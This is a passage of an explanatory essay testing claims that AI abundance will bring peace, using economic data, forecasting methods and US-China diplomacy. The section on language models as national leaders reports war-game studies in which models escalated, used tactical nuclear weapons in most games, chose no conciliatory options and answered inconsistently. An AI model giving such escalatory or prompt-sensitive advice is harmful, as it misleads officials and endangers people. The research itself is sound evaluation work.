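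The scoring is logarithmic, so a lead of 20 points means the professionals gave about 22% more probability to what happened than the machines did, and a lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3% more. Machines closed nearly the whole gap in a year, and they can answer thousands of questions at little cost. Governments could reasonably start using them for questions about the next few months, such as whether a ceasefire will hold.

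This kind of skill may not carry over to questions about whole political orders. Suppose one forecaster thinks a democracy has a 0.5% chance of collapsing each year and another thinks the chance is 2%. On a question that closes in six months, they will answer about 0.25% and 1%. If the democracy survives, their scores will differ by less than one point, so the contest barely distinguishes them. Over thirty years, however, the same beliefs imply a 14% and a 45% chance of collapse, a difference that would matter greatly to anyone drafting a constitution.

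A collapse would separate their scores by well over 100 points, but one would rarely happen. If the contest followed 20 such democracies for six months, the chance of at least one collapse would be 5% if the first forecaster was right and 18% if the second was. Forecasters become skilled by finding out quickly and often that they were wrong, which almost never happens on questions like this.

Short-term questions also reward skills that lose their value over decades. A good forecaster reads the latest news, notices that most things stay the same for six months, and updates faster than everyone else. These skills are little help in judging forecasts of a world where machines do most of the work, because there is no news from that world yet and such forecasts assume that things will not stay the same.

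Researchers can't easily test today's AI on old long-range questions either. Text up to 2026 includes accounts of the Soviet Union's collapse, so a system trained on it could answer Tetlock's questions from 1988 without forecasting anything. Researchers would have to train a system only on text written before 1988, or ask current systems about the next 25 years and wait until 2051.

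## Which parts of the claims can be tested now?

Each of the four links between AI and peace implies something researchers can already measure, even though nobody can yet check a forecast about 2051. Every few months, statistical offices publish useful figures on abundance and how widely people share it. There is less evidence on whether people and states want different things and act accordingly, and it comes from experiments and from how governments have behaved while AI advanced.

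### Output, prices and incomes

The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year. Musk's forecast of a tenfold rise by 2036 requires average growth of about 26% a year, and every slow year raises the rate needed afterwards. If growth stays at 3% until the end of 2030, the economy will have to grow by 44% a year for the next six years. If it stays at 3% until the end of 2032, the economy will have to grow by 70% a year for the next four. The forecast could therefore become very hard to believe several years before its deadline.

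Total output is a poor measure of AI's effect, because building a data centre adds to output even if nobody uses it. A better measure is output per hour worked in hospitals, law firms and warehouses, which use AI but don't make it. If AI is producing abundance, output per hour should rise fastest in the industries that use it most.

Hassabis's argument depends on cheap energy and water, so electricity prices matter more to it than the price of a chatbot's answer. In 2025, American household electricity prices rose faster than overall consumer prices, partly because data centres needed so much power. Hassabis expects cheap energy to come later, so this doesn't refute him, but prices will have to start falling for his argument to hold.

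The simplest measure of sharing within a country is the part of its output that goes to workers. In American business it was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. But it had been falling since about 2000, so AI can explain only a small part of the decline.

Payroll records can isolate AI's effect better. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark. Both studies cover systems much weaker than those of 2026, so repeating them with this year's payrolls would be more informative than debating which was right.

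How countries share the gains from AI is harder to measure. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they tracked, and China 15%. But a country without data centres could still gain a lot by buying cheap AI services. Comparing economic growth in countries that mainly buy AI with growth in those that sell it would show whether this is happening.

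### Do people want different things when they expect plenty?

Some evidence suggests that growth changes how people think about conflict. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Sahil Chinoy and colleagues report that people think less in zero-sum terms if their country's economy grew quickly while they were young. This supports the optimists, but the effect would arrive late, since a leader who is 60 in 2036 grew up before 1996.

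Other wants seem to depend on what other people have. In the 1990s, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked staff and students at Harvard's school of public health whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the $50,000.

Researchers could test the claim about war more directly with a survey. They would tell a random half of the participants that AI will soon make their country ten times richer, then ask everyone whether the country should risk war over a gas field, and over an inhabited island that it claims. Hassabis's argument predicts that the first group will be less willing to fight for the gas. The claim that abundance would end war implies that they will also be less willing to fight for the island. The survey would be cheap, but voters' answers might not match what their leaders would do.

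### Language models as national leaders

Several researchers have had language models play governments in a crisis. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, eight imaginary nations, all run by the same model, chose each day for two weeks from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, ten times each.

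All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a clear tendency to de-escalate later. They built up their armed forces even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2% of its actions in the neutral scenario. A version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7%, and in one case the generated reason was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept, and all five models are now obsolete.

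Newer models reasoned much better but didn't become peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention before choosing an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

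All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. But no model picked any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent de-escalate only 25% of the time.

Payne also found reasoning typical of preventive war in every game about a rising and a declining power. The design of the games weakens this as evidence for the theory of commitment problems. Claude's reasoning in one of them included the line "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", so the model was partly repeating its instructions. Every game also ended with a winner, which gave players little reason to compromise.

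Three other experiments used simpler tasks:

- Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games in which players repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. The best outcome for a player was to attack while the others held back.
- Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing an opponent that could not retaliate. Five recommended a nuclear launch in most conditions, even when their side was already winning.
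- Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions on nuclear policy. In crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of the 2024 experiment on one small model and found that better instructions restrained it. In all the later experiments, small changes in the set-up or the question could have large effects.

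| Study | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbaum and Panter | The model had to consider de-escalation before acting | Average escalation score of 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Payne | The scenario had a deadline (GPT-5.2) | Tactical nuclear weapons used in 17% of games | 100% |
| Touchent | The prompt was in Japanese, not English (Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the sides level) | Launch in 93% of runs | 17% |
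| Chupilkin | Players could send each other messages | War in 65% of games | 42.5% |
| Jensen and colleagues | The model advised North Korea, not the United States | Nuclear threat or use in 10% of answers | 31% |

Some of these comparisons are harder to interpret than others. Payne's deadlines came with different stories, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Advice to North Korea and the United States should perhaps differ, because their situations differ.

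A model that changes its advice when nothing else has changed is harder to defend. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of all the crisis questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that consulted such a model once would not know whether the answer was typical.

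Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature, because a few words of instruction can greatly reduce escalation. But if one sentence can make a model cautious, an official who wants a war can probably write one that makes it aggressive, and then present its answer as impartial.

These experiments are useful tests of AI advisers, but they don't show how states with AI would behave. A president can delay, call the other side, consult allies or ignore the advice, and will face the consequences. The multiple-choice format also creates some of the aggression. Two of the models that Jensen and colleagues tested refused to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time. But when the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, all 14 answers that chose it proposed cooperation with conditions. The study had no human answers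 for comparison, so it can't show whether the models were more warlike than officials would have been.

None of these experiments tested the effects of abundance either. Researchers could do so in Chupilkin's game by telling some players that peace will multiply everyone's wealth a thousandfold and that war will destroy the gain. If Drexler is right, these players should attack less often than players who expect total wealth to grow by half. For evidence about governments, researchers would need to randomly assign real officials to crisis games with or without an AI adviser and compare how often the two groups reach a settlement.

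### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

The United States and China held talks on AI more often in 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a September summit to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

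The most specific result is an agreement between Trump and Xi, described by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the understanding President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the new agreement will work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would keep even the narrower promise.

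The two leaders also disagreed about regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the meeting, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. The same talks covered tariff cuts worth roughly $60 billion and an extension of the trade truce. The two countries were therefore cooperating on trade while the United States was trying to keep China behind in AI.

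Britain wants a broader agreement. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would have four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
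- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these limits what armies may do with AI or says how countries should share the wealth it creates.

Military budgets show no sign that governments expect to need fewer weapons. World military spending rose by 9.4% after inflation in 2024, to 2.5% of world output, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In June 2025, NATO agreed that its members should spend 5% of their output on defence and related security by 2035. Hassabis expects abundance to begin in 2030. Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains most of NATO's decision, but a government that believed Hassabis might have asked whether it would still need to spend that much in 2035.

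Expected abundance doesn't seem to have softened the rivalry yet. The agreements that governments have reached or proposed mostly address the shared danger of losing control of AI, which rivals can want to avoid even if they don't expect AI to make them rich. Optimists can reply that few leaders believe in abundance, so Drexler's condition hasn't been met, and that the trade truce is a start. Pessimists can say that statements are easy to make and that the chip controls show what the US government really wants.

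Both explanations fit the events of 2026, so those events are only weak evidence for one over the other. Suppose a year like this one had a 50% chance of happening under the optimists' theory and a 60% chance under the pessimists'. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should now give the optimists' theory about a 45% chance of being right. Stronger evidence would be a concession that required a sacrifice, such as opening a data centre to a rival's inspectors, or records of leaders choosing restraint because they expected AI to make both countries richer.

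### How to build and score a conditional forecast

A conditional forecast needs a condition, an outcome and a deadline for each. A forecaster might put the chance of a great-power war by 2040 at 10% if the United States and China sign an AI treaty with inspections by 2030, and at 20% if they don't. If they don't sign one by then, only the 20% forecast can be scored.

The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of war without a treaty, and there is no treaty and no war, the score is 0.2² = 0.04. A conditional forecast like this can be scored only if its condition is met, so researchers have to ask many such questions to judge a forecaster's skill. As with prices in futarchy, the difference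 between the forecasts with and without a treaty isn't necessarily the treaty's effect, because countries that already get on well are more likely to sign one.

A forecast that can't be scored until 2040 is little help to a government deciding now. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore looks for questions that will be resolved early and whose answers would most change a long-range forecast. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 such questions about the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each possible answer would change their view of that risk. Interview questions that would be resolved by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites.

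Suppose someone puts the chance of a great-power war by 2060 at 30% and wants to know which of two questions about 2030 to watch.

| Question about 2030 | Chance of yes | Risk of war if yes | Risk of war if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US and China have inspected each other's data centres? | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Will world output have grown by 6% in any year? | 50% | 32% | 28% |

Both rows average out at 30%, as they must. The value of a question is the average squared change in the forecast:

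inspections: 0.2 × 0.16² + 0.8 × 0.04² = 0.0064

growth: 0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.02² = 0.0004.

The question about inspections is 16 times as informative as the one about growth, even though the growth question sounds closer to the claim that abundance brings peace. But the method relies on people's own estimates of how they would change their minds, which could be wrong, and the panel had only eight people.

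Breaking a forecast into steps is another way to find questions that can be answered early. One of the four factors in the model by Kempkey and colleagues is how often great powers back opposite sides in small wars, which researchers could count every year. But no one could score the forecast or compare the value of the questions until someone put numbers on the factors.

### Eight predictions to check

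These predictions restate the four links as questions that can be checked by a set date. Several of the thresholds are debatable, but thresholds are useful only if people fix them before the results come in. Two of the eight predictions concern government, where trials of AI have so far left final decisions to officials. The other six concern abundance and war.

| Prediction | Link | What would count against it | Date | How much it would tell us |
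|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output grows by at least 10% in some year | Abundance | Growth stays below 10% every year | End of 2032 | A lot about Musk's date, little about slower abundance |
| Electricity costs households in the US, China and the EU half as much as in 2025, after inflation | Abundance | Prices are at or above their 2025 level | End of 2035 | A fair amount about Hassabis's route to abundance |
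| Where AI raises growth above 5% a year, the typical household's income keeps up with output | Sharing | It grows less than half as fast | End of 2032 | A lot about sharing within countries, nothing about sharing between them |
| People told to expect abundance are less willing to risk war, even over territory | Changed wants | They are less willing only over resources, or there is no difference | End of 2027 | A little, since voters aren't leaders |
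| If American growth exceeds 5% a year for three years, the US and China spend a smaller share of output on their armed forces than in 2025 | Changed wants | Either country's share rises | End of 2035 | A lot if the shares rise; less if they fall, since output may simply have outrun budgets |
| The US and China let each other inspect at least one AI data centre | Action by states | No inspection takes place | End of 2030 | A lot if it happens, little if it doesn't, since both camps could explain that |
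| Officials with AI advisers settle more simulated crises than officials without them | Action by institutions | They settle as many or fewer | End of 2028 | A fair amount about AI advice in government, nothing about abundance |
| Governments that use AI most keep courts and parliaments as strong as similar governments do | Action by institutions | Their courts and parliaments lose more power | End of 2032 | Some, though few countries will have automated their police or armies by then |
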